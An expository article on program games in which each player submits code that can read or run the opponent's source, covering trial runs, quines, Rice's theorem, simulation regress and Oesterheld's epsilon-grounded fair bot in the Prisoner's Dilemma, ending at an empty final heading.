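# Running an opponent's program on your own source code in one-shot program games

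## Program games and the argument for a single run

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the opponent's program and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. Many authors call these open-source games. The idea goes back to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and it drew attention because programs that read each other can sustain cooperation where ordinary players cannot. Researchers have since studied program games experimentally. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write the programs and found cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive strategies among them.

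A player who has the opponent's program can run it as well as read it. The player can give it their own source code as input and see which action it returns. The opponent's program will receive the same input in the real game, so this single run may return exactly the action it will play. Whether it does depends on conditions that are easy to leave unstated.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

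| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. Defecting also earns more on average when the other player's choice is uncertain. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is 1 + q more.

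According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs. Two players who follow it get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, and some of the papers below use 4 where this table has 5.

### Playing through a program

In the program game, each player submits a program, p₁ for player 1 and p₂ for player 2. A referee runs each program with the other's text as input and looks up the two resulting actions in the table. Player i receives uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where uᵢ is that player's payoff in the underlying game (notation from Oesterheld 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). Players can still choose any original action by submitting a program that ignores its input, such as one that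 always defects, but they now also have many ways to make their action depend on the opponent's program.

Program games rely on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces this idea to John von Neumann's early work on computers. When a program runs its opponent's program on its own source code, it uses the opponent's program as instructions and its own as a file.

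The *reader* is the player, or that player's program, that runs the other player's program to learn its action. The *rival* is that other program. The *trial run* is the reader's execution of the rival on the reader's source code, and the *official run* is the execution of the rival that counts toward the payoffs.

In the standard version of the game, the players submit their programs simultaneously, so only the programs see each other's code before the players have committed. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) contrasts this with a model in which players receive information about each other's behaviour directly, whereas programs in a program game receive code and must infer any behaviour themselves. The trial run therefore happens inside the reader's program while the referee is executing it. A player who obtains the rival's code early can also do the trial run by hand, and the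 reasoning is the same as long as the player then submits the exact source used in the trial run.

A game needs an action from every player, and a program may never produce one. It can loop forever or output something that is not an action. The literature has several ways of dealing with this:

- Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program halts, and imposes a very bad payoff on anyone who submits a faulty program.
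- Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, restrict the game to a set of programs that all halt when they meet one another.
- Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives each player a default action, which the player takes if the program fails to deliver a legitimate one. Oesterheld allows the same, with defection as the natural default.

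Rubinstein calls his rule arbitrary, and the choice of default can matter. In the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to pick the same option but disagree about which, he finds that a program giving a best response to every possible opponent exists when the two default actions coincide but not when they differ. The examples below take defection as the default. The default applies only to the official run, so a reader who starts a trial run of a program that never halts will keep waiting and get no action back.

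### Program equilibrium and the exact-copy program

A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs, one for each player, such that neither player could earn more by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the strategies are programs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Oesterheld names Howard's and McAfee's papers as the first to show that program equilibrium allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

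The exact-copy program, which has several other names including CliqueBot, does this in one line. It cooperates if the opponent's source is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each program finds that the two texts are identical and cooperates, so both players earn 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining exact-copy program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation in a game played only once.

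This does not refute the dominance argument, which compares actions while holding the other player's action fixed. In the program game, changing one program can change the other program's action. Against the exact-copy program, "always defect" earns 1 and a second exact copy earns 3, so unconditional defection is no longer dominant. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player can earn more than 1 against an opponent who always defects. Tennenholtz's general theorem implies that, for the payoffs above, a program equilibrium exists for every payoff pair that gives each player at least 1 and that the players could reach with independent *mixed strategies* (probability distributions over actions).

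The rule works because it refers to text, and a comparison of two files always has an answer. Rubinstein compares it with "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which sounds more sensible but is less well defined. When both players follow that second rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule does not determine which of them happens.

Comparing source text also makes the exact-copy program fragile. If two programmers write it independently and one types an extra space, the files differ, both programs defect, and the players get 1 each, even though they intended the same thing. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, objects that Howard's version cannot cooperate even with very slightly different programs of its own kind, and widens the rule to cover a whole family of similar programs. Oesterheld checks the exact-copy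 program against four cooperative programs that others had designed to be more robust. The four cooperate with one another (given suitable settings for two of them), but when any of them plays the exact-copy program, both defect.

A trial run avoids this problem because it returns the rival's action, which doesn't depend on the spacing or variable names in the rival's code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) say that a program that runs its opponent has the advantages of being easy to implement and working against programs that are hard to interpret.

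### How a program gets hold of its own source

A program can run its opponent on its own source code only if it has access to that code. The simple solution is for the referee to give each program both its opponent's source code and its own. Oesterheld generally assumes this, and adds that the same results hold without this assumption.

Rubinstein and Nakayama do without it: in their models no program receives its own text. At first sight this looks fatal. A program cannot carry its complete text inside itself as a quotation, because the program consists of the quotation plus the code around it, and is therefore longer than what it quotes. The way out is a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own source. It stores a template of itself with a gap in it, and then fills the gap with the template. Here is a complete reader in Python, where `rival` holds the opponent's source, `run` executes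 a program on a given input, and `play` submits an action:

```
x = 'x = %r\nme = x %% x\nplay(run(rival, me))'
me = x % x
play(run(rival, me))
```

The first line stores the template, in which `%r` marks the gap. The second line inserts the template, in quotation marks, into its own gap. The result is the text of all three lines, character for character, and the program stores it under the name `me`. The third line runs the rival on that text and plays whatever action comes back, a sort of instantaneous tit-for-tat. (Two copies of this program would call each other without end.)

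Rubinstein describes a less direct program with the same behaviour. It searches a list of all possible machines until it finds its own description, then runs the opponent on that description. It halts exactly when the opponent halts against it, and gives the same output. Nakayama uses a more general tool, the second recursion theorem, which is a standard result about computable functions. It guarantees that for any computable function f of two numbers there is a program with code number e that outputs f(e, y) on every input y. In effect, a programmer can use "my own code number" anywhere in a program's definition, and some program will satisfy that definition. If f(e, y) is the output of program y on input e, the theorem gives a program that runs every opponent on e, the program's own code number.

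### The rival's action as a function

In most formal models of program games, the opponent's source is the only thing that a program's action can depend on. Real programs have more to go on. To keep track of it, write the rival's action as

a = p(s, r, t, e, k)

where p is the rival and

- s is the reader's source code,
- r is the string of random bits that the rival draws,
- t is the time at which it runs and the computing budget it has,
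- e is outside state, such as a file or a web page that the rival consults,
- k is private context, meaning information that only the rival's side holds.

If the referee also gives the rival its own source, that text is the same in every run and can count as part of p.

It is standard to treat a randomising program as a function. Oesterheld models such a program as one that receives an infinite string of random bits and then runs deterministically, so its output depends only on its inputs, including those bits. For example, a program that should cooperate outright with probability 1/8 checks whether its first three bits are all zero.

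The last four items are *extra inputs*, meaning anything besides the opponent's source that can change a program's action. A program *accesses* an extra input if it reads that input, and *depends* on it if a different value could change the program's action. For example, suppose a program writes the time to a log file and then always cooperates. It accesses the clock but does not depend on it. A *self-contained program* depends on none of the four extra inputs, so its action is p(s). The exact-copy program is self-contained.

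### The argument in premises

With this notation, the case for a single run takes four premises.

1. The action that the rival will play is the value of its program on these inputs in the official run: a = p(s, r, t, e, k).
2. The reader knows s exactly. The text that it hands to the rival in the trial run is the text that the rival receives in the official run.
3. The trial run halts, and it does so before the reader has to commit to an action.
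4. Each of r, t, e and k either does not matter, in the sense that the rival's action does not depend on it, or has the same value in both runs.

Therefore the trial run returns the action that the rival will play.

Primes mark the trial run's values. The trial run returns a value by premise 3, and that value is p(s, r′, t′, e′, k′) by premise 2. Replacing r′ with r does not change the value, by premise 4, because either the two are equal or the rival's action does not depend on them. The same holds for t′, e′ and k′, so the value equals p(s, r, t, e, k), which is a by premise 1. This argument does not require understanding the rival's code or assuming that whoever wrote it is rational. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour, and under these premises it also proves what the program does in the official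 run.

Premise 4 holds automatically for a self-contained rival. For example, a rival might cooperate with any program shorter than 500 characters and defect against the rest. The three-line program above doesn't need to understand the reason for this rule. It passes its own text to the rival, which counts far fewer than 500 characters and returns C. In the official run, the rival counts the same characters and returns C again.

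## Why one run can reveal the rival's action, and what that decides

The trial run of the 500-character rival showed that it would cooperate with the three-line reader. It didn't show how the rival treats a program of 600 characters, but the reader didn't need that information. A rival's *policy* is the whole function p, which gives its action against every possible opponent, while its action against this particular opponent is the single value p(s). Rice's theorem, the standard result on the limits of predicting programs, is about the policy rather than the single value.

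### The rival's policy

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list one by one. In a program game, the corresponding set is the opponents with which a rival cooperates. Some rivals cooperate with every opponent and others do not, so no program can correctly decide from source code, for every rival, whether that rival cooperates with every opponent.

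The reason is that no program can decide, for every program M, whether M eventually stops (the halting problem), as Alan Turing proved. Suppose a checker could tell whether any rival cooperates with every opponent. Take a program M and write a rival that first runs M and then cooperates, whoever the opponent is. If M stops, this rival cooperates with everyone. If M runs forever, the rival never answers, and the referee assigns it the default action, defection. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

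Rice's theorem can be proved without self-reference, so the difficulty does not arise just because programs in these games read programs that read them. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) starts from Hilbert's tenth problem: no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has an integer solution. For each equation, the proof constructs two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like a program that has the property in question, and the second like a program that lacks it. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. A checker for the property would therefore classify the two programs differently exactly when the equation has a solution. Comparing its results would decide every equation, which no algorithm can do.

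Rice also showed that admitting only programs that always halt does not help either. A rival could count the characters in its opponent's text, run M for that many steps, then defect if M has stopped and cooperate otherwise. This rival always returns an action. Since opponents can be of any length, it cooperates with all of them exactly when M never stops, and no general method can decide whether a program ever stops. Yet against the three-line reader, whose text has 79 characters, it runs M for 79 steps and returns an action.

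Rice points out that special methods will still exist for particular functions. For example, it is easy to see that a program consisting of "always defect" defects against everyone. But the theorem does affect premise 4 of the argument for a single run, because whether a rival's action depends on an extra input is a question about all the values that input could take. No general method can tell whether an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers, so the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* check whether the opponent accesses them.

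### The rival's action against one opponent

Without a time limit, it is also undecidable whether a rival cooperates with one particular opponent. The rival that runs M and then cooperates ignores its opponent's text, so it cooperates with the three-line reader exactly when M stops. A method that predicted every rival's action against that one reader would again solve the halting problem.

Running the rival's program reveals its action only if the run ends. Until then, the program running it cannot determine whether the rival's program will never finish or just needs another second.

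A time limit removes this difficulty. Suppose the rules stop every program after k steps and assign defection to any program that has not answered. The reader runs the rival for k steps. If the run returns an action, that is the rival's action, and if it does not, the rival's action is defection. This works provided that the reader's own allowance is large enough to complete the run. Hemaspaandra and Rothe make the same distinction in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. Rice's theorem concerns the set of inputs that a program accepts. Whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 is decidable, because one can check by running it for seven steps.

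The trial run and the official run need not have identical limits. In Brossard's formal model, a program receives an input together with a number of steps, and returns either a result or nothing. A result that appears within k steps stays the same for every larger number of steps. So if the trial run finishes early, the reader needs to know only that the official run will last at least as long. (A rival that reads its own time allowance and acts on it has an extra input, and falls outside this model.)

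In principle, a fixed limit also makes the policy decidable. Within k steps, a rival can read at most k characters of its opponent's text, which leaves a finite number of cases to try. In practice, there are too many to try. With 95 printable characters, there are 95⁵⁰⁰ texts of length 500, a number with 989 digits, while the trial run has to cover only one text.

Some programs try to find out what a particular opponent will do against them by searching for a proof instead of running the opponent. DupocBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues analyse, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds none. If the proof system proves only true statements, finding a proof means that the opponent cooperates. A failed search doesn't show that the opponent defects, because a longer proof might exist or the opponent might cooperate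 unprovably. A completed run returns the opponent's action, whether that is cooperation or defection.

Running the rival also requires less access to it than proof does, or than prediction by a language model that reads the source, because the reader doesn't have to see the code. Duclaux and colleagues mention deployed AI models that outsiders can query without access to the weights. A reader that can only query the model could still do a trial run if it could send its own source as the query and get the answer the model would give in the game.

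### A trial run, line by line

The following rival is self-contained but hard to make sense of. The variable `text` holds its opponent's source.

```
n = 1
for ch in text:
    if ch == '(':
        n = n + 1
if 'run(' in text:
    n = 2 * n + 1
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
play('C' if steps % 2 == 0 else 'D')
```

The reader is again the three-line program, which passes its own 79-character source to this rival. That source contains four opening brackets, two in the stored template and two in the last line.

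| Lines | What happens in the trial run | n | steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n starts at 1 | 1 | |
| 2–4 | The scan adds 1 for each of the four opening brackets | 5 | |
| 5–6 | The text contains `run(`, so n doubles and gains 1 | 11 | |
| 7 | The step counter starts at 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 8–10 | n runs through 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 11 | 14 is even, so the rival plays C | 1 | 14 |

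The official run starts from the same 79 characters and goes through the same values, so the rival plays C there as well.

The rival's policy is harder to work out than its action. The loop halves an even number and replaces an odd number n by 3n + 1. The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in number theory, states that this process reaches 1 from every positive whole number. When an opponent's text doesn't contain `run(`, its number of opening brackets determines where the loop starts, which can be any positive whole number. This rival therefore answers every opponent if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true. Understanding the policy first would require settling the conjecture, while the trial run only had to follow the process from 11.

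### Why the rival must get the reader's own source

A reader might test the rival on a *stand-in*, a program other than the reader's own, because a stand-in can be simpler. The obvious choice is CooperateBot, which always cooperates and is written here as `play('C')`. This code has one opening bracket, so the bracket-counting rival starts its loop from 2, reaches 1 after one step and plays D, even though it plays C against the reader.

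The difference in that example is an accident of counting, but a rival can also produce it on purpose. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid chains of programs that run each other by looking for a property called niceness. A nice program does not try to exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. A program that could recognise niceness could cooperate with nice opponents and defect against the rest.

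The post's first attempt, NiceProbeSimulator, runs its opponent on CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This works on a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Such a program can defect only if its opponent does, so it always cooperates with CooperateBot.

The post then gives a counter-program, AntiNiceProbeSimulator, which runs its opponent on an empty value instead of a program. It plays whatever action the opponent returns, and defects if the opponent crashes.

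1. NiceProbeSimulator runs the counter-program on CooperateBot.
2. The counter-program runs CooperateBot on the empty value. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns C, so the counter-program returns C.
3. NiceProbeSimulator therefore cooperates.
4. In the official run, the counter-program runs NiceProbeSimulator on the empty value. NiceProbeSimulator tries to execute the empty value as a program and crashes, so the counter-program defects.

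With the payoffs above, the counter-program earns 5 and NiceProbeSimulator earns 0. The post concludes that an opponent can spot any test against a naive strategy (one that ignores its opponent), and that patching this particular trick would not help because the opponent can always see which program it is facing.

The three-line reader avoids the trap because it passes its own source to the counter-program. In the trial run, the counter-program runs the reader on the empty value, the reader crashes, and the counter-program returns D. The official run also returns D, so the reader, having copied the D, earns 1 instead of 0. A rival can recognise the reader's text and treat it specially, but a self-contained rival will do so in both runs because it receives the same text each time.

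The post's second attempt, NiceProbeInspector, changes the rival instead of the opponent. It replaces every call in the rival's code that runs the opponent with the fixed answer C, then analyses whether the edited code can still return D. If the edited code cannot, NiceProbeInspector cooperates. The idea is that a nice program defects only because a simulation has returned D, so it should be unable to defect when every simulation returns C.

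The counter-program, AntiNiceProbeInspector, runs its opponent on DefectBot, which always defects, and cooperates if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The edit replaces this call with C, so the edited program always cooperates and passes NiceProbeInspector's inspection. The unedited program runs NiceProbeInspector on DefectBot, gets D, and defects, so NiceProbeInspector again cooperates with a program that defects.

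NiceProbeInspector can avoid this problem by replacing only the calls in which the rival runs its opponent on the rival's own source, leaving the call with DefectBot unchanged. The rules would then have to forbid programs from renaming the opponent, because the edit would miss a call written as `dummy = opponent; dummy(self)`. Even with this fix, two copies of NiceProbeInspector defect against each other, because neither contains a call that the edit would replace and the analysis cannot resolve what is left. A program can also pass the inspection but defect in the game, for example because it runs out of time.

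NiceProbeSimulator computes p(s′) for a stand-in s′, and NiceProbeInspector analyses an edited rival p′, so neither evaluates p(s). Both can be right about many rivals, but their results need not match the official run, and someone who knows the method can write a rival for which they differ.

### What an edit changes

A small edit can turn the reader itself into a stand-in. Suppose its author adds the comment `# (` at the end of the third line. Python ignores comments, so the program behaves exactly as before, but its text now has a fifth opening bracket. Given the new text, the bracket-counting rival starts its loop from 13, needs 9 steps and plays D.

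The reader would not detect this, because its stored template lacks the comment. It rebuilds the old text, with four brackets, and passes that to the rival. The trial run returns C, so the reader plays C. But the referee gives the rival the new text, so the rival plays D and the reader earns 0. Premise 2 has failed, although every run halted and the rival is self-contained.

If the author also adds the comment to the template, the text has six opening brackets. The loop then starts from 15 and takes 17 steps, so the rival plays D, and this time the trial run correctly returns D. The earlier run returned the correct action for the earlier text. Every edit creates a new input, and the author needs a new run to know the rival's action on it, even if the edit doesn't change what the program does.

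### Who can do the trial run, and when

Under simultaneous submission, only the submitted program can do the trial run, and its text is fixed by then. It can still choose its action based on the result, but the rival also receives the instructions for that choice because they are part of s. For example, if s contains "run the rival, then defect", the rival's input includes the plan to defect.

An author who has seen the rival's published program is in a stronger position, if the other player can no longer change it. The author can write a draft, run the rival on it, look at the action and write another draft. Each draft takes one run. Against the bracket-counting rival, the search might go like this, with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs:

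| Draft | Opening brackets | Loop starts at | Steps | Rival plays | Draft plays | Author earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-line reader | 4 | 11 | 14 | C | C | 3 |
| `play('C')` | 1 | 2 | 1 | D | C | 0 |
| `play('D')` | 1 | 2 | 1 | D | D | 1 |
| `play('D')  # (` | 2 | 3 | 7 | D | D | 1 |
| `play('D')  # ((` | 3 | 4 | 2 | C | D | 5 |

An author who saw the C in the first row and submitted `play('D')`, hoping to earn 5, would earn 1, because the rival played C in response to different source code. Two more drafts produce a program that does earn 5, the highest payoff in the game, and the author can stop there without understanding the rival.

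Publishing first is therefore risky for a program with an arbitrary rule like this one, but it can be an advantage for a program with a better rule. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld considers a program that copies its opponent, as the three-line reader does. If one player submits this program and the other chooses a program afterwards, the second player has a reason to cooperate. If the second player tests drafts against it, a draft that always defects gets D in return and earns 1, while a draft that always cooperates gets C and earns 3. No draft can earn 5, because the copying program never cooperates with a defector. Game theorists call games with this order of moves Stackelberg games, which Filan describes as a kind of one-way transparency.

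### What the reader can do with the answer

How much the rival's action determines what to play depends on the payoffs and on the rule the reader applies to the result.

Consider a coordination game with options A and B. Both players earn 2 if both choose A, both earn 1 if both choose B, and neither earns anything otherwise. Suppose the reader's author believes the rival will play A with probability q. Without a trial run, choosing A earns 2q on average and choosing B earns 1 − q. A program that does the trial run can match the rival every time, so it earns 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q on average. Its improvement over the better choice without the run is the smaller of 2q and 1 − q. This is largest at q = 1/3, where the run raises the average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

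In this game, the best reply to a known action is to copy it, but copying doesn't guarantee the best outcome. If the trial run returns B, the program that ran it can do no better than play B and earn 1. An author who is still testing drafts might find another version against which the same rival plays A.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply to either action, so a reader that runs the rival and then plays the best reply always defects. As long as the rival's action stays fixed, this reader earns the same as it would by defecting without a trial run.

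The run matters only if the reader uses the result in some other way and the rival's action depends on that use. The standard example is a reader that plays whatever action the run returns. Suppose its rival is NiceProbeSimulator, which runs its opponent on CooperateBot and cooperates if it gets C. When the three-line reader starts its trial run, NiceProbeSimulator runs a copy of the reader on CooperateBot, and that copy runs CooperateBot on the reader's source. CooperateBot returns C, so the copy also returns C and NiceProbeSimulator cooperates. The trial run therefore returns C, the reader plays C, and both players earn 3.

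If the reader plays the best reply instead of copying, it runs the rival and then defects. NiceProbeSimulator runs this reader on CooperateBot and gets D, so it defects, and both players earn 1. Both readers learned the rival's true action from a trial run. Their payoffs differed because the copying reader would have answered C with C, while this one would have answered it with D, and NiceProbeSimulator's test detected that difference.

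An author who had seen NiceProbeSimulator beforehand could still do better than copying by submitting a program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against every other program. NiceProbeSimulator would cooperate with it, and the author would earn 5.

A rival that ignores its input is a harder case for the copying rule. When the three-line reader meets CooperateBot, the trial run returns C, so the reader copies it and earns 3, though defecting would have earned 5. Copying loses nothing against DefectBot, because D is the best reply to D. The trial run returns the same C for CooperateBot as for a rival that rewards copying. To tell them apart, the reader would have to determine whether the rival would still cooperate if the reader defected.

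In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says this is intuitively the right question but is hard to ask inside a program game. The reader is one program with one action against this rival, so "if I defected" describes something that may never happen. Filan adds that a program which simulates its rival can run the rival on a different program or on itself, but has no obvious way to run the rival on a version of itself that defects. Different rules could allow such experiments. Oesterheld mentions games in which programs can run each other but cannot read each other's source, where a program could replace all the rival's calls to it with a chosen action.

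Within the ordinary rules, existing solutions test for particular kinds of unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot, a program from research on proof-based cooperation, checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot and can safely defect if the opponent would cooperate even then. The check accurately shows how the rival would treat DefectBot, but Oesterheld notes that this differs from whether PrudentBot's own defection would make the rival defect, and finds such checks hacky.

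Oesterheld also doubts that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. A player might choose at random between CooperateBot and NiceProbeSimulator, which cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. Let w be the probability that the player submits CooperateBot. A reader that copies every rival earns 3 against either program. A reader that defects against CooperateBot and copies every other rival earns 5 against CooperateBot and 1 against NiceProbeSimulator. Its average is 5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w, which exceeds 3 only if w is above 1/2. A reader could still do better by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against NiceProbeSimulator, so Oesterheld imagines a longer list in which each program checks that the opponent cooperates with the program below it.

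The difficulty mostly disappears for an author who has the rival's published program and can still change their own draft. The author can run CooperateBot on `play('D')`, see that it plays C, and submit `play('D')` for a payoff of 5. This test is reliable because the author submits the same text that was tested. If a program did the same run during play, the result might not apply, because the referee gives the rival that program's actual source, not `play('D')`.

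## When each program runs the other

Premise 3 requires the trial run to halt before the reader has to act. It did in the games traced so far, because each rival either never ran the reader or ran it on some other input, as NiceProbeSimulator did when it ran the reader on CooperateBot. The premise fails when the rival also starts by running its opponent on its own source.

### The regress, call by call

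Suppose both players submit the three-line reader, which runs its opponent on its own source and copies the result. Call the two programs A and B. The referee starts the official run of A:

| Call | Program | Input | First thing it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B's source | Runs B on A's source |
| 2 | B | A's source | Runs A on B's source |
| 3 | A | B's source | Runs B on A's source |
| 4 | B | A's source | Runs A on B's source |

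The third call is the same computation as the first, program A with B's source as input. This proves that the first call never finishes. If it did, the third call would finish in fewer steps, because it takes up only part of the first call. But identical computations take the same number of steps. The official run of B never finishes for the same reason.

This endless chain is called the *regress*. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives it as the reason for looking beyond simulation. On a real computer, the chain ends in a crash because every unfinished call takes up memory. Whether the chain runs forever or crashes, neither program submits an action, so the referee assigns defection to both and each player earns 1.

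The regress occurs whenever each program has to run the other on its own source before it can answer. The two programs don't have to be identical, or even use the result. A program that runs its opponent and then defects regardless of the result also gets stuck against the three-line reader.

If only one program runs the other, there is no regress. The bracket-counting rival reads the reader's text but never executes it, so the reader's official run takes two calls, first to the reader and then to the rival. A regress can also be avoided if one player publishes the copying program first, because the other player can do any running by hand and then submit a program such as `play('C')`, which runs nothing. When both players submit simultaneously, neither knows whether the other's program will run theirs.

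### Why two perfect predictors can contradict each other

No method of learning the opponent's action, whether running its program or something more powerful, can work for both programs in every game.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins if the two sides agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. Suppose that each player's program always learns the other's action and plays the best reply to it. The matcher's program must then show the same side as the mismatcher's, and the mismatcher's program must show the opposite side to the matcher's. None of the four possible pairs satisfies both requirements:

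| Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Program that fails to play its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Mismatcher's |
| Heads | Tails | Matcher's |
| Tails | Heads | Matcher's |
| Tails | Tails | Mismatcher's |

So at least one of the programs must predict wrongly, give no answer, or play something other than its best reply. This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about halting. It takes a supposedly perfect predictor and builds a program that does the opposite of the prediction.

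The argument shows that two programs can't perfectly predict each other in every game, but one program can still predict the other. If the mismatcher's program simply shows heads, the matcher's program can run it, show heads and win. Both programs can also predict each other correctly in games that have a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, which is a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection, and the coordination game from the previous section has two. In matching pennies, the programs could correctly predict each other's probabilities, since showing heads half the time is a best reply to an opponent who does the same, but neither could predict which side the other would show.

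An outcome is consistent if it fits both programs' conditional rules, which need not prescribe best replies. If one program copies its opponent and the other plays the opposite of its opponent, no outcome is consistent, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's approach looks for consistent outcomes. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such outcomes or none, so the search isn't an algorithm for choosing an action.

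The regress between two copies of the three-line reader is not a case of the diagonal argument, because two valid outcomes exist. The programs reach neither outcome because every call must make another call before it can return an action.

### Cooperating without looking, once in a while

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the chain with a small change. His program, the *ε-grounded fair bot*, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. With ε = 0.05, the last line of the three-line reader becomes:

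```
if random() < 0.05:
    play('C')
else:
    play(run(rival, me))
```

Here `random()` draws a number between 0 and 1, and `me` is again the program's own source. (The stored template has to change to match.) When the bot meets a copy of itself, the official run of A might go like this:

| Call | Program | Number drawn | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.62 | Runs B and waits | Copies C from call 2 |
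| 2 | B | 0.31 | Runs A and waits | Copies C from call 3 |
| 3 | A | 0.88 | Runs B and waits | Copies C from call 4 |
| 4 | B | 0.02 | Cooperates without running A | C |

For any positive ε, the chain of calls ends with probability 1. It can end only in a call that cooperates outright, and every earlier call copies that C, so both bots cooperate and each player earns 3.

The length of the chain is easy to work out. There is always a first call. There is a second with probability 1 − ε, a third with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the mean number of calls:

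1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε

At ε = 0.05, the mean is 20 calls. In the AXRP interview, Filan also gives (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here because it leaves out the first call. The chance that a chain runs longer than 100 calls is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The referee needs an official run of each bot, so the whole game takes 40 calls on average.

Against DefectBot, the bot cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it runs DefectBot, gets D and defects. At ε = 0.05 this takes 1.95 calls on average, and the bot earns 0.95 while DefectBot earns 5 × 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.2. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of calls when two copies of the bot play each other. At ε = 0.01, DefectBot earns 1.04, but two copies need 100 calls for each official run.

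The bot draws random numbers against every opponent, but its action depends on them only against some opponents. Against a copy of itself it plays C whatever the numbers are, so a trial run returns the same action as the official run even though the two runs draw different numbers. Against DefectBot, the two runs can return different actions.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

DefectBot earns 1.2 against the bot and a cooperator earns 3, but a player could also try something in between. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. When the bot runs it, the opponent draws new random numbers, so the bot cooperates with probability

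c = ε + (1 − ε)q

independently of what the opponent does in the official run. The opponent earns 3c on average by cooperating and 1 + 4c by defecting, so its overall average is

q · 3c + (1 − q)(1 + 4c) = 1 + 4c − q − qc.

The opponent's expected payoff is 3 at q = 1. As a function of q, it is a downward-curving parabola with slope 1 − 3ε at q = 1, so always cooperating is a best reply as long as ε is at most 1/3. At ε = 0.4, the opponent would do slightly better by cooperating with probability 5/6, which earns about 3.02. Oesterheld states the limit as 2/3 because the temptation payoff in his version of the game is 4 instead of 5.

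He also shows that only one of the two programs needs a positive ε. The original three-line reader can therefore play an ε-grounded bot without infinite regress. Only every second call in the chain can stop it, so the reader's official run takes 2/ε calls on average (40 at ε = 0.05) and still returns C.

Oesterheld compares the bot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The call that cooperates outright corresponds to the first round, and each call that copies another call's result corresponds to a later round. He turns other strategies into programs in the same way, but only those that respond solely to the opponent's last move. The method doesn't cover strategies that also depend on their own last move, such as repeating it after the opponent cooperates and switching after the opponent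 defects.

Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since the two bots keep calling each other and always arrive at C. Oesterheld largely agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and either draw the length of the chain directly, without making the calls, or return C immediately, since copying a C any number of times still gives C. Both shortcuts require some analysis of the opponent's code, which the plain bot doesn't need.

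### Running more than one rival

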